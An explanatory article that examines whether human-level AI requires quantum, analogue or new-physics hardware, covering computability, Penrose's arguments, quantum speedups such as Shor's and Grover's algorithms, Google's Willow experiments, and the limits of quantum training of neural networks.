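# Does human-level AI need quantum or quantum-gravity computers?

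## What does it mean to say that human-level AI needs special hardware?

Almost every artificial intelligence system in use runs on digital chips, broadly like those in phones and laptops. Some physicists, philosophers, AI researchers and company executives have argued that such chips will never be enough for human-level AI. They think it will require a quantum computer (which calculates with the quantum states of matter), an analogue device (which represents numbers by continuously varying quantities such as voltages), or a machine based on physics that nobody has yet worked out. The best known of them is the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human understanding is not computation at all.

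Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Some definitions are stricter. Katja Grace and her colleagues' 2022 survey of AI researchers defined it as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023). According to *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, an account of an interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, most people take AGI to mean a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human. None of these definitions mentions consciousness, so a machine could meet any of them without feeling anything.

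### Computable and efficient

A digital computer works step by step on bits, each 0 or 1. The standard mathematical model of this process is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It moves along an endless tape of cells, reads one cell at a time, and follows a finite table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. A digital computer with enough time and memory can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. A problem is computable if some Turing machine can solve it, however long that takes.

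Some problems are not computable. Turing's classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or will run for ever. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

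People are not obviously better than computers at telling whether a program will ever stop. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell whether it stops would have settled Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that no such number exists. Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it stops. His proof doesn't settle whether human mathematicians can do something that no program can, but Penrose thinks they can.

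A method is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, use the example of bubble sort, a simple way to sort a list, which in the worst case takes about n² steps for n items. For a hundred items that is 10,000 steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same machine about 40 trillion years. Grabowska and Gunia give factoring large whole numbers as a task that digital computers cannot do efficiently. It is still computable, since a machine can try every possible divisor in turn and eventually find the factors.

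Much of the confusion about quantum computers comes from not distinguishing problems that a digital computer solves too slowly from problems it cannot solve at all. An ordinary quantum computer can factor numbers in far fewer steps than the known digital methods need, but a Turing machine could compute everything a quantum computer can, given enough time.

All this concerns symbols on a tape. Applying it to brains requires a claim about nature, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine, given random bits, can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. A plain Turing machine does the same thing every time, whereas some physical processes appear to be random, and Grabowska and Gunia recount how examples like these quickly refuted an early version of the thesis that mentioned neither random bits nor precision. They prefer what the philosopher Gualtiero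 Piccinini called the "modest" thesis, which covers only functions that a physical device can compute. But random bits account for chance, and "any desired precision" accounts for quantities with endless decimals.

If the thesis is true, a big enough digital computer could reproduce whatever a brain does, including everything the person would say or write. The thesis is an empirical claim, so it could turn out false. The exceptions that Grabowska and Gunia list are all hypothetical: machines that exploit loops in time, exotic spacetimes or infinitely precise numbers, or that complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss a subtler case, based on a proof by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards. They showed that certain differential equations, the kind of equation physicists use to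 describe change, have solutions that no digital computer can compute. This result is purely mathematical, and Campero and colleagues leave open whether a brain does anything uncomputable in this way.

### Four claims and what they predict

People who argue about special hardware usually have one of four claims in mind:

1. Digital hardware is enough. If anything is missing, it is better software, more data or more chips.
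2. Digital hardware is enough in principle but too slow or too costly in practice, so human-level AI will need quantum or analogue machines.
3. Human thought includes steps that no Turing machine can perform, so human-level AI will need new physics.
4. A digital machine can be as intelligent as a person, but it cannot be conscious.

If digital hardware is enough for human-level AI, digital machines can be built to do every kind of intellectual work that people can. They may be bad at some kinds for years, but engineers will eventually fix that.

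If the problem is that digital machines need too many resources, they should keep improving for a while and then stall short of human level, because each further gain would take more chips and electricity than anyone can supply. The shortfall would be one of degree, and it would shrink whenever someone found a more efficient method. This claim therefore depends on a good estimate of how much computing human-level work takes.

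If human thought is non-computable, the prediction is much sharper. People can do some kind of work that digital machines cannot, however many chips they have, and that ordinary quantum computers cannot do either. A Turing machine can store the answers to any finite list of questions, so no single exam could strictly refute this claim. The useful evidence is how machines perform on new problems of the kind that supposedly needs non-computable insight. Penrose chose mathematical understanding, based on Gödel's theorem about truths that a formal system cannot prove.

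The claim about consciousness implies nothing about performance. Campero and colleagues illustrate this with integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ that depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another. A network in which signals run only forwards, with no loops, has a Φ of zero, but it can implement any input-output function. On this theory, an unconscious system can do whatever a conscious one does, so someone who accepts the theory can still expect human-level AI on digital chips next year.

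Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness, distinguishing between "not computable", "computable but intractable" and "essentially analogue". Arguments about intelligence need the same distinctions. For example, an argument that brains are analogue might mean that digital copies are impossible, or only that they are inefficient.

### Penrose's four positions

Penrose has his own way of dividing up the territory, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review by the philosopher David Chalmers, reproduces the four positions. In paraphrase:

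- A: All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is by itself enough to produce conscious awareness.
- B: Awareness comes from the brain's physical action. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not be aware.
- C: Awareness comes from the brain's physical action, and no computer can even simulate that action properly.
- D: No physical, computational or other scientific account can explain awareness.

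Penrose holds C. Someone who holds A or B can accept that a digital machine might do everything a person does, but they disagree about whether the machine would be conscious. The scheme does not consider the computing resources required, so someone who holds A could still think that the right computation would take a billion years on silicon.

Chalmers objects that the list mixes three questions: what it takes to simulate our physical action, what it takes to evoke awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. One can answer each by saying that computation is enough, that physics beyond computation is needed, or that even physics is not enough. Chalmers places the philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle, the neurophysiologist John Eccles, Penrose, and himself among the 27 possible combinations, though he qualifies Searle's placement with "may be".

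| | Simulating the brain's action takes | Evoking awareness takes | Explaining awareness takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | computation | computation | computation |
| Chalmers | computation | computation | more than physics |
| Searle | computation | physics beyond computation | physics beyond computation |
| Penrose | physics beyond computation | physics beyond computation | physics beyond computation |
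| Eccles | more than physics | more than physics | more than physics |

Only the column on simulation matters for human-level AI. On Chalmers's reading, Searle gives the same answer about simulation as Dennett, one of the firmest defenders of the computational mind, even though many readers take Searle's Chinese room as an argument that AI must fail. That thought experiment is meant to show that a program can shuffle symbols correctly without understanding them. Position D is compatible with any of the others. Chalmers accepts both A and D, holding that the right computation would produce a conscious mind but that science would still not have explained why. He also doubts that Penrose's move from computation to physics helps explain consciousness, since it is no clearer why a quantum process should give rise to experience than why a computation should.

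Human-level AI does not strictly require simulating a brain. A machine that could simulate a brain could do a person's intellectual work, but a machine might also do that work in a quite different way. Human-level AI might therefore be possible even if brains cannot be simulated.

### Who has held what

The idea that advanced AI and quantum computers belong together is older than any useful quantum computer, but some accounts overstate its history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) hardly makes this connection, although Grabowska and Gunia cite it as tying the development of superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human brains) to computing power driven by quantum technology. Bostrom expected successors of ordinary chips to reach the brain's capacity within the first quarter of the twenty-first century. He mentions quantum computing in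 a note, as something that "maybe" deserves consideration in the longer term. He also calls the idea that the brain relies on quantum effects for high-level thought implausible, and assumes throughout that it is false.

Grabowska and Gunia also cite a 2013 essay by Goertzel that counts quantum computing among the technologies of a coming "singularity", a period of runaway technological change. The essay presents quantum computing as something that will help, but Goertzel explicitly discussed whether it is needed in a 2021 mailing-list discussion, *Toward a Useful General Theory of General Intelligence*. He said that quantum computers would probably allow even smarter machines, but that digital computers could support intelligence beyond the human level. He doubted that the first breakthrough to human-level AI would need anything other than digital computers, and thought the first digital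 AGIs might make the quantum breakthroughs.

Some executives have made stronger claims. Peter Chapman, then head of the quantum computer maker IonQ, argued in The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* (2020) that strong AI is probably quantum mechanical, because the brain is an electrochemical machine and digital computers could not simulate the chemistry of a neuron even after a million years of progress. This assumes that human-level AI must copy that chemistry, and Chapman gave no reason to believe it. Asked about quantum computing and machine learning, he said that he had not spent enough time on it to really understand it. Ryan Welsh, who ran the language-software company Kyndi, went further in AI Time Journal's *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Quantum Computing* (2022) and called quantum computing "necessary". He argued that a general intelligence would have to query an enormous structure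 of knowledge, and that a digital machine would not answer before the heat death of the universe. That might be true if the machine had to search the whole structure, but Welsh himself described AI as a collection of shortcuts for avoiding such searches.

Tim Dettmers, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington who specialised in running large neural networks, made a more careful version of the argument that classical computers would need too many resources. In the online discussion *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), he wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He did not think that the brain uses quantum computing in any helpful way. He argued that the brain does its computing in a small volume on about 20 watts, that silicon built as densely would overheat, and that spreading the work over many chips is limited by the speed of light and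 by networking. He allowed for perhaps a further hundredfold gain, far less than he thought AGI would need, and saw quantum computers as the only real way out, with his hopes centred on 2035 to 2037.

Another participant answered that light travels about 1,500 kilometres in the five milliseconds a neuron takes to pass on a signal, so even a computer the size of the Moon could keep pace with a brain. This addresses the limit set by the speed of light, but not the problem of heat. The disagreement also depended a good deal on how AGI was defined. Dettmers wanted a machine that never makes "silly" mistakes. He said that if it only had to beat people on average, he would largely agree with Ethan Perez, a participant who saw a 25 per cent chance of reaching AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, most likely around 2029.

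Dettmers returned to the physical limits of computing in a December 2025 essay, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dan Fu of Together AI, which rents out computing for AI, replied within days. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers use current chips far below their capacity, and that designing software and hardware together could yield another tenfold gain.

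The philosopher David Pearce combines two of the claims. He starts from the binding problem, the puzzle of how the brain joins colour, shape and position into one perceived object when it processes them in different places. Pearce thinks that binding requires quantum effects. He concludes that digital computers will never efficiently perform real-world tasks that depend on binding, and will never be conscious in any interesting sense. Better robots running on digital chips would be evidence against the first conclusion but not the second.

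It is hard to say how common such views have been among AI researchers. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI whether quantum computing or "hypercomputing" (computing what no Turing machine can) would be necessary. The highlights they published do not include the answers.

Chapman, Welsh and Dettmers wanted faster machines, and a quantum computer might in principle be one. Penrose, unlike the others, argues that the brain does something non-computable. He looks for its source in an undiscovered physics that would join quantum theory and gravity, at work in microtubules, the protein tubes of a cell's internal skeleton. If he is right, neither a laptop nor an ordinary quantum computer would be enough for human-level AI, because both can do only what is computable.

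## What can a quantum computer do that a digital computer cannot?

Quantum computers are faster than digital ones at some tasks, but they cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Both facts follow from the way qubits behave.

### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, is a physical object, such as a superconducting circuit, with two states labeled 0 and 1. It can also be in a superposition of the two. A pair of qubits has four basic states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a superposition gives each of them a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, and in general they are complex numbers. Measuring the qubits gives only one of the four states, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, so the four squares must add up to 1. The measurement leaves the qubits in the observed state, and the other amplitudes are lost.

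A quantum program is a series of gates, operations that change the amplitudes of one or two qubits at a time. Peter Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, gives a two-qubit example. His gate leaves 00 and 01 alone and changes the other two states as follows:

- 10 becomes (10 + 11)/√2
- 11 becomes (10 − 11)/√2

If the qubits start in 10, the gate gives 10 and 11 an amplitude of 1/√2 each, so a measurement shows either one with probability ½. The odds are the same if they start in 11. Now suppose they start in the superposition (10 − 11)/√2. If this just meant that the qubits were in one of the two states and we didn't know which, the odds after the gate would still be even. But the gate acts on both parts, and the result is

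½(10 + 11) − ½(10 − 11) = 11.

The two contributions to 10 cancel and the two contributions to 11 add up, so a measurement is certain to show 11. This cancelling and adding is called interference. If the qubits had started in (10 + 11)/√2, the result would have been 10. The two superpositions differ only by a minus sign, and they would give the same odds if measured before the gate. Designing a quantum algorithm means arranging the gates so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

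### Does it try every answer at once?

A quantum computer can put every possible answer into superposition and run a checking program on all of them together, but getting the right answer out is difficult. The common explanation that quantum computers are fast because they do calculations in parallel instead of one after another, given in NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Quantum Computing Breakthrough With Willow Chip* (2025), leaves out this difficulty. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) considers a search for one marked item among N. If a quantum computer checks all N in an equal superposition and someone then measures it, the measurement picks an item at random. The chance that it is the marked one is 1/N, the same as for a digital computer that checks one item at random.

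Lov Grover found a better method, which he published in 1996 as *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*. For example, two qubits can represent four items, each starting with amplitude ½. The checking program flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, so the amplitudes are now ½, ½, ½ and −½, and their average is ¼. The next step reflects each amplitude a about that average, changing it to 2 × ¼ − a. The amplitudes of the three wrong items drop to 0 and that of the marked item rises to 1. This finds the marked item with certainty after one check, whereas a digital computer might need three.

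With more items, one round is not enough. Each round at first adds about 2/√N to the marked item's amplitude, so bringing the amplitude close to 1 takes a number of rounds proportional to √N. *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information* gives the number as π√N/4, whereas a digital computer needs N/2 checks for an even chance of finding the item. For a million items, that is about 785 checks compared with 500,000.

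Bennett and colleagues proved that a quantum computer that can only check candidates needs on the order of √N checks to reliably find one marked item among N. They compare two runs of the same program, one with nothing marked and one with a single item marked. The runs can differ only through checks that touch the marked item. Each check spreads a total probability of 1 over the N items, so T checks spread a total of T, and at least one item must receive T/N or less. Marking that item changes the final state by at most about T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, the two final states are almost the same, and no measurement can reliably tell them apart.

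### Simulating a quantum computer on a digital one

Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, called amplitudes (strictly one fewer, as Shor notes). A digital computer can store these amplitudes, update them for each gate by ordinary arithmetic, square their sizes at the end and use random bits to choose an outcome with the right probability. It has to round the amplitudes, but it can keep as many digits as the desired precision requires. More generally, Hardy points out in *Quantum gravity computers* (2008) that a digital computer can simulate any quantum system with a finite number of basic states as accurately as we like.

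For this to hold, Shor requires the numbers that define each gate to be computable. Otherwise, someone could encode the answers to the halting problem in the endless digits of an amplitude, though an engineer would already have to know those digits to set the gate that way.

The memory needed for the simulation doubles with every added qubit. A complex number usually takes 16 bytes, so 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop. Fifty qubits need about 18 petabytes, or 18 million gigabytes, and 300 qubits need about 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

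A digital computer can use less memory by taking more time. In Shor's example, two paths lead to the final state 10, one from each part of the starting superposition. They contribute ½ and −½, which add up to 0. In a program of any length, the amplitude of an outcome is likewise the sum of the contributions of all the paths that lead to it. Dorit Aharonov's review *Quantum Computation* describes how a digital computer can work out one path, add it to a running total, and reuse the memory for the next. The memory needed grows only modestly with the size of the program, but the number of paths can double with every gate, so the time grows exponentially.

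Computer scientists compare quantum and digital computers using classes of yes-or-no problems. BPP contains the problems that a digital computer with random bits can solve efficiently with a small chance of error, and BQP contains those that a quantum computer can. PSPACE contains the problems that a digital computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. As Bennett and colleagues recount, Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani proved that BPP lies within BQP and BQP lies within PSPACE. A digital computer can therefore solve every problem in BQP, given enough time.

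Nobody has proved that BQP is larger than BPP. A proof would also settle a major open problem by showing that PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems that a digital computer can solve efficiently without random bits. The belief that quantum computers are faster therefore rests on particular problems for which people have looked hard for a fast digital method and not found one.

### Where the speed comes from, and where it runs out

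The best example is factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, and the widely used RSA encryption system depends on this. Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, take a number such as 7 and look at the remainders when its powers are divided by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Halving the period gives 7² = 49, which leaves remainder 4. The numbers on either side of that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (For larger numbers, one takes the greatest common divisor of each neighbour with the number to be factored, and now and then has to start again with a different number instead of 7.)

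For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of exponents and compute all the remainders in superposition. It then applies a series of gates called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except near values that reveal the period. A digital computer then calculates the period from the measured value. The number of steps grows only as a power of the number of digits.

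*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares quantum factoring with the best known digital method, whose running time grows faster than any power of the number of digits. The largest number in the comparison that anyone has publicly factored with the digital method has 250 digits. The work was spread over many processor cores and would have taken a single core about 2,700 years. A fast digital method might still exist, since no one has proved otherwise.

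Quantum computers could also simulate molecules and materials. The electrons in a molecule are themselves a quantum system, so simulating them directly on a digital computer runs into the same doubling as simulating qubits. The physicist Richard Feynman originally suggested quantum computers for this reason in the early 1980s. This difficulty is also the sound part of Peter Chapman's argument that digital machines could never simulate the chemistry of a neuron. But Kammerlander and colleagues, many of whom work for companies that build quantum computers, are cautious about the potential gains. Finding the lowest energy of a molecule is a central task in chemistry, and quantum computers can do it efficiently only if they start from a state close to the right one. It is not yet known whether anyone can prepare such states for the molecules that chemists care about. Digital approximations also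 work well for many molecules, because their electrons are less entangled (less bound up in joint quantum states) than they could be. Researchers have recently used them to make progress even on the iron-molybdenum cluster of nitrogenase, a standard test case for quantum algorithms.

Grover's search applies much more widely than either of these, since almost any puzzle can be treated as a search. For a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices, trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years, while Grover's method would take about ten days at the same rate. With 200 choices, Grover's method would also take tens of trillions of years, and a real quantum computer is unlikely to manage a billion checks a second. Kammerlander and colleagues leave square-root speedups such as Grover's out of their survey because the extra work of correcting errors in early machines will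 often outweigh them.

Many important problems in scheduling, design and logic are NP-complete. Proposed solutions to them are easy to check, and an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts do not expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems efficiently, though the argument that advanced AI needs quantum computers would be much stronger if they could. According to the review *Theory of quantum computation*, the usual reason is that solving these problems is widely thought to be essentially like searching without any clues, and in that case Grover's speedup is the best possible. Factoring is different because interference can exploit its repeating remainders. Bennett and colleagues stress that their proof of the search limit does not rule out an efficient quantum method for NP-complete problems,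 because it covers only methods that run the checking program without examining how it works. A cleverer method might exploit the program's inner workings.

### Google's Willow experiment

The strongest recent claim of a quantum speedup comes from Google's Willow chip. In *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, Abanin, Acharya and colleagues (2025) used it to measure out-of-time-order correlators, which physicists use to study how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The machine runs a random series of gates, disturbs one qubit, runs the same gates backwards, and then measures a different qubit. Without the disturbance, the backward run would undo the forward run and return the measured qubit to its starting value. The disturbance makes the result depend on the details of the gates, much as in the butterfly effect. The second-order version of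 the measurement runs the gates forwards and backwards twice, which lets many more paths interfere.

Willow had 103 working qubits, and the largest of these experiments used 65. Measuring one circuit took 2.1 hours. Abanin and colleagues estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 3.2 years, or about 13,000 times as long, with the best digital method they knew. They could not check the 65-qubit results directly, so they tested the chip on circuits of up to 40 qubits, which a cloud computer with 11.5 terabytes of memory could simulate exactly in three hours each. They scored accuracy on a scale where higher is better and about 0.7 means no relation to the true values. On the interference part of the second-order correlator, Willow scored 3.9 and a fast approximate digital method scored 1.1. On the simpler first-order correlator, the digital method was about as accurate as the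 chip.

Another quantum computer could check the 65-qubit results, but none had done so when they came out, according to Science News' *Quantum ‘echoes’ reveal the potential of Google’s quantum computer*. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was not involved, told reporters that he was "thrilled" by a result that a second machine could repeat. He added that commercial usefulness and reliable error correction were still big challenges, NDTV Profit reported.

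Claims like this have a mixed record. In 2019, Google announced that an earlier quantum chip had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Better digital methods gradually reduced that estimate, and in 2024 a cluster of 1,432 graphics chips did the task in 86 seconds (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026, *Quantum Advantage*). The 10,000-year estimate was based on the best digital method known at the time. The figure of 3.2 years is too, so it could also fall.

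The Willow result has held up better so far. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) tested it against a digital technique that had overturned earlier claims by other companies. In *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, they found that with moderate computing resources the technique already failed on 23 qubits. They work at Google, so they had an interest in the outcome.

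In November 2026, two groups published efficient digital methods for simulating qubits arranged in a line. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D* (Lewis, Mele and colleagues, 2026), also largely from Google, proves that its method works for first-order correlators. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026), from IBM and several universities, handles both first- and second-order correlators. Its method relies on the physical assumption that chaos in the circuit makes most of the possible paths cancel, so a digital computer can ignore them. The paper supports this assumption with theory and numerical tests. Chaos was supposed to make the task hard, but in one dimension it helps the digital computer. Willow's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, where the number of paths that matter grows much faster,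 and the paper leaves that case open.

Another Willow experiment beat a limit that applies only to players who may not communicate, so it does not show that a quantum computer can do something a digital one cannot. Infobae's *El juego que ninguna computadora común puede ganar siempre* (2026) describes a game in which two players fill in a row and a column of a three-by-three grid with +1s and −1s. The numbers in the row must multiply to +1 and those in the column to −1, and the players win if they agree on the square where the two cross. Without communicating, players using any ordinary strategy can win at most 88.9 per cent of the time, but Willow won 98.3 per cent. A single digital computer that sees both the row and the column can win every time.

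### Why this does not help Penrose

A quantum computer cannot perform any non-computable task, however many qubits it has, because a digital computer can simulate it, though slowly. For example, if a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, a digital computer could solve it too by simulating the quantum computer, but Turing proved that no digital computer can.

If digital computers are too slow for human-level AI, a large quantum computer might help, provided the slow part of the work is something like factoring or simulating molecules. It cannot supply the non-computable step that Penrose thinks human understanding involves. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson disagrees with him about nearly everything else but credits him with seeing clearly that the brain could go beyond what a Turing machine can do only by using physics we do not yet have.

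## Would a quantum computer speed up the training of AI?

A neural network contains a huge number of adjustable values called weights. To train it, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method, gradient descent, uses a lot of energy. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, estimate that training one large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, or ten hours' output from a nuclear power station. If digital machines failed to reach human level because training took too much energy, a quantum computer that trained networks in far fewer steps might overcome that limit.

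### The case for "Quantum AI"

Maria Spiropulu is a particle physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum AI lab. They predict that AI and quantum computing will have merged by AI's hundredth anniversary, which they place around 2050.

Spiropulu and Neven's boldest figures concern training. Suppose there are n training examples, the network has about n weights, and training goes through the examples t times. Each pass runs n examples through n weights, so a digital computer needs about t × n² steps. They say a quantum computer would need only about n + t × log n steps, because loading the examples takes n steps and each pass after that takes log n.

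With a trillion examples and ten passes over them, the digital computer needs 10²⁵ steps. The quantum computer needs 10¹² steps to load the data and then about 400 to train the network, so its total is ten trillion times smaller.

The formulas leave out how long each step takes. A reliable, or "logical", qubit consists of many error-prone physical ones, and correcting their errors slows every operation. Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer, in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), assumed that a future quantum computer would take 10 microseconds per logical operation. At that speed, a trillion loading steps would take 116 days. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish all 10²⁵ digital steps in 28 hours. If ordinary electronics could write the data into the quantum computer's memory, loading might take only minutes, so the comparison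 depends heavily on how that memory works. The formulas also depend on the kind of network being trained.

### What kind of network?

The quantum formula comes from Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd (2021), in *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks*. It applies to networks with extremely wide layers. In such a network each weight moves so little during training that one can predict the result without running gradient descent at all. For a new example, the trained network's average output is

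kᵀK⁻¹y

Here y lists the correct labels (+1 or −1) of the n training examples, and k lists the new example's similarity to each of them, as measured by the network. K is an n-by-n table of the similarities between the training examples themselves. Training now means solving n linear equations. A quantum algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009 can do this in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log n, provided that most entries in the table are zero and small errors do not change the solution much.

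The proof covers fully connected networks that sort examples into two classes. Zlokapa and colleagues tested the method in digital simulations that used up to 512 training images to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They also got good results with a type of image network outside the proof. They expect the approach to extend to transformers, the networks behind language models, but did not test this. Real language models differ importantly from these idealised networks because their weights change a lot during training and they develop new internal features.

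On this test, the quantum method is exponentially faster than gradient descent, but not exponentially faster than a simple digital shortcut. In the deep networks that the proof covers, K is almost diagonal, which means that each training example counts as similar to itself and hardly similar to any other. When Zlokapa and colleagues dropped the entries off the diagonal, the accuracy on 8s and 9s stayed the same. Without those entries, there are no equations left to solve. The output is a vote among the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the new one, and a digital computer can estimate the result from a random sample of them. It needs roughly as many examples in its sample as the quantum computer needs repeated measurements, because both numbers depend in the same way on how clear the majority is. With the other image network, keeping a few more entries improved the accuracy,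 so the shortcut would do slightly worse there.

### Getting the data in

The quantum formula also assumes a quantum random access memory, or QRAM. Ordinary memory takes an address and returns the item stored there. A QRAM would take a superposition of addresses and return a superposition of the matching items in one query. Nobody has built one of a useful size. Spiropulu and Neven call large-scale QRAM "still aspirational" and say it remains an open question how to make one both fast and reliable.

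*From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026) explains why quantum memory is so much harder than ordinary memory. A memory is like a branching tree with the data at the tips. An ordinary memory follows a single path, so it operates about 40 switches to find one item in a trillion. A superposition of all the addresses goes down every path, so every switch has to operate. The controller cannot skip switches by checking which addresses a query contains, because that would be a measurement and would destroy the superposition. If each switch needs a laser pulse or active error correction, a single query takes about a trillion operations, whereas the formula allows only about 40 for a whole round of training.

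A memory like this is called active. The equipment needed to drive a trillion switches could instead run an ordinary program on a vast number of parallel processors. Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, prove that most of the quantum advantage in linear algebra disappears once one accounts for this alternative. A passive memory would avoid the problem, because the query would travel through the device without outside control, much as light travels through a system of mirrors. Jaques and Rattew think existing proposals are unlikely to produce a passive memory that uses few resources and works at large scale.

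Error correction makes the problem worse, because correcting every part of a passive memory turns it into an active one. *A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM* (Dalzell, Gilyén and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an error-corrected memory would need quadrillions of physical qubits to query just 8 gigabytes. The paper gives a way to use a noisy, uncorrected memory device with a small error-corrected processor, but a digital computer has to rewrite the whole dataset once for every bit of the address, or about 36 times per query for 8 gigabytes. The noisy device does not exist yet, and Dalzell and colleagues know of no fully convincing proposal for building it, though nothing rules it out in theory.

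The most hopeful reply is that ordinary memory uses more energy than the picture of a tree suggests. Common memory chips refresh every cell every 32 to 64 milliseconds, whether or not anyone is reading it, and people accept this because it takes so little energy. Zhang and colleagues think a QRAM might be similar. Its energy use would still grow with its size, but each item would need so little that the growth would hardly matter.

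### Getting the answer out

A quantum computer that solves a trillion equations stores the solution in the amplitudes of about 40 qubits. Measuring them gives at most 40 bits and destroys the rest of the solution. Reading out a trillion numbers, even at one bit each, would therefore take at least 25 billion runs of the whole algorithm.

Zlokapa and colleagues avoid this problem by never producing the weights of a trained network. Their algorithm classifies one new example as plus or minus, and must be run again for each further example. That might suit a scientist with a few hard cases to classify, but it would not produce a model that a company could copy onto ordinary chips and offer to millions of people.

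### Dequantization

Some quantum speedups have vanished because someone found a better digital method. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that seemed exponentially faster than any digital one. Two years later, in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, Ewin Tang presented a digital algorithm whose running time, like the quantum algorithm's, grows only as a power of the logarithm of the amount of data.

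The data are a table of customers and products, and both algorithms assume that a few basic types of taste explain most of it. The quantum algorithm needs the table in a special data structure that lets it quickly prepare a state whose amplitudes match the entries. Tang realised that the same structure lets a digital computer pick entries at random with probabilities proportional to their squares, as measuring the quantum state would. Since there are only a few types of taste, a small sample of rows and columns chosen this way is enough to work out what a customer would probably like. The earlier comparison was unfair because it gave the quantum computer carefully prepared data and the digital computer raw data.

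Researchers call this dequantization. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has since removed many other exponential speedups in machine learning, although the quantum algorithms often keep a more than quadratic advantage. Tang's method needs tables with a simple underlying pattern, so it does not apply to the table K in the algorithm of Zlokapa and colleagues. Researchers are also unlikely to dequantize the solving of linear equations in general. Any problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently can be written as such equations, so a fast digital method for all of them would mean that quantum computers have no exponential advantage at anything, including factoring.

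### Barren plateaus

Another approach is to replace the neural network with a quantum circuit. The circuit's gates have adjustable settings, which a digital computer tunes by gradient descent, using measurements of the circuit's output. This approach needs no QRAM, and small versions run on existing quantum computers.

Jarrod McClean, Neven and colleagues found a serious obstacle in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (2018). If the circuit is deep and its settings start out random, the gradient is almost certain to be tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. This happens because the circuit spreads its state over a space with 2ⁿ dimensions for n qubits, where the measured quantity averages out to nearly the same value whatever the settings are. The training program then can't determine which way to adjust the settings. If the gradient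 halves with each added qubit, for example, it is about 10⁻¹⁵ at 50 qubits, and distinguishing that from zero would take about 10³⁰ runs of the circuit.

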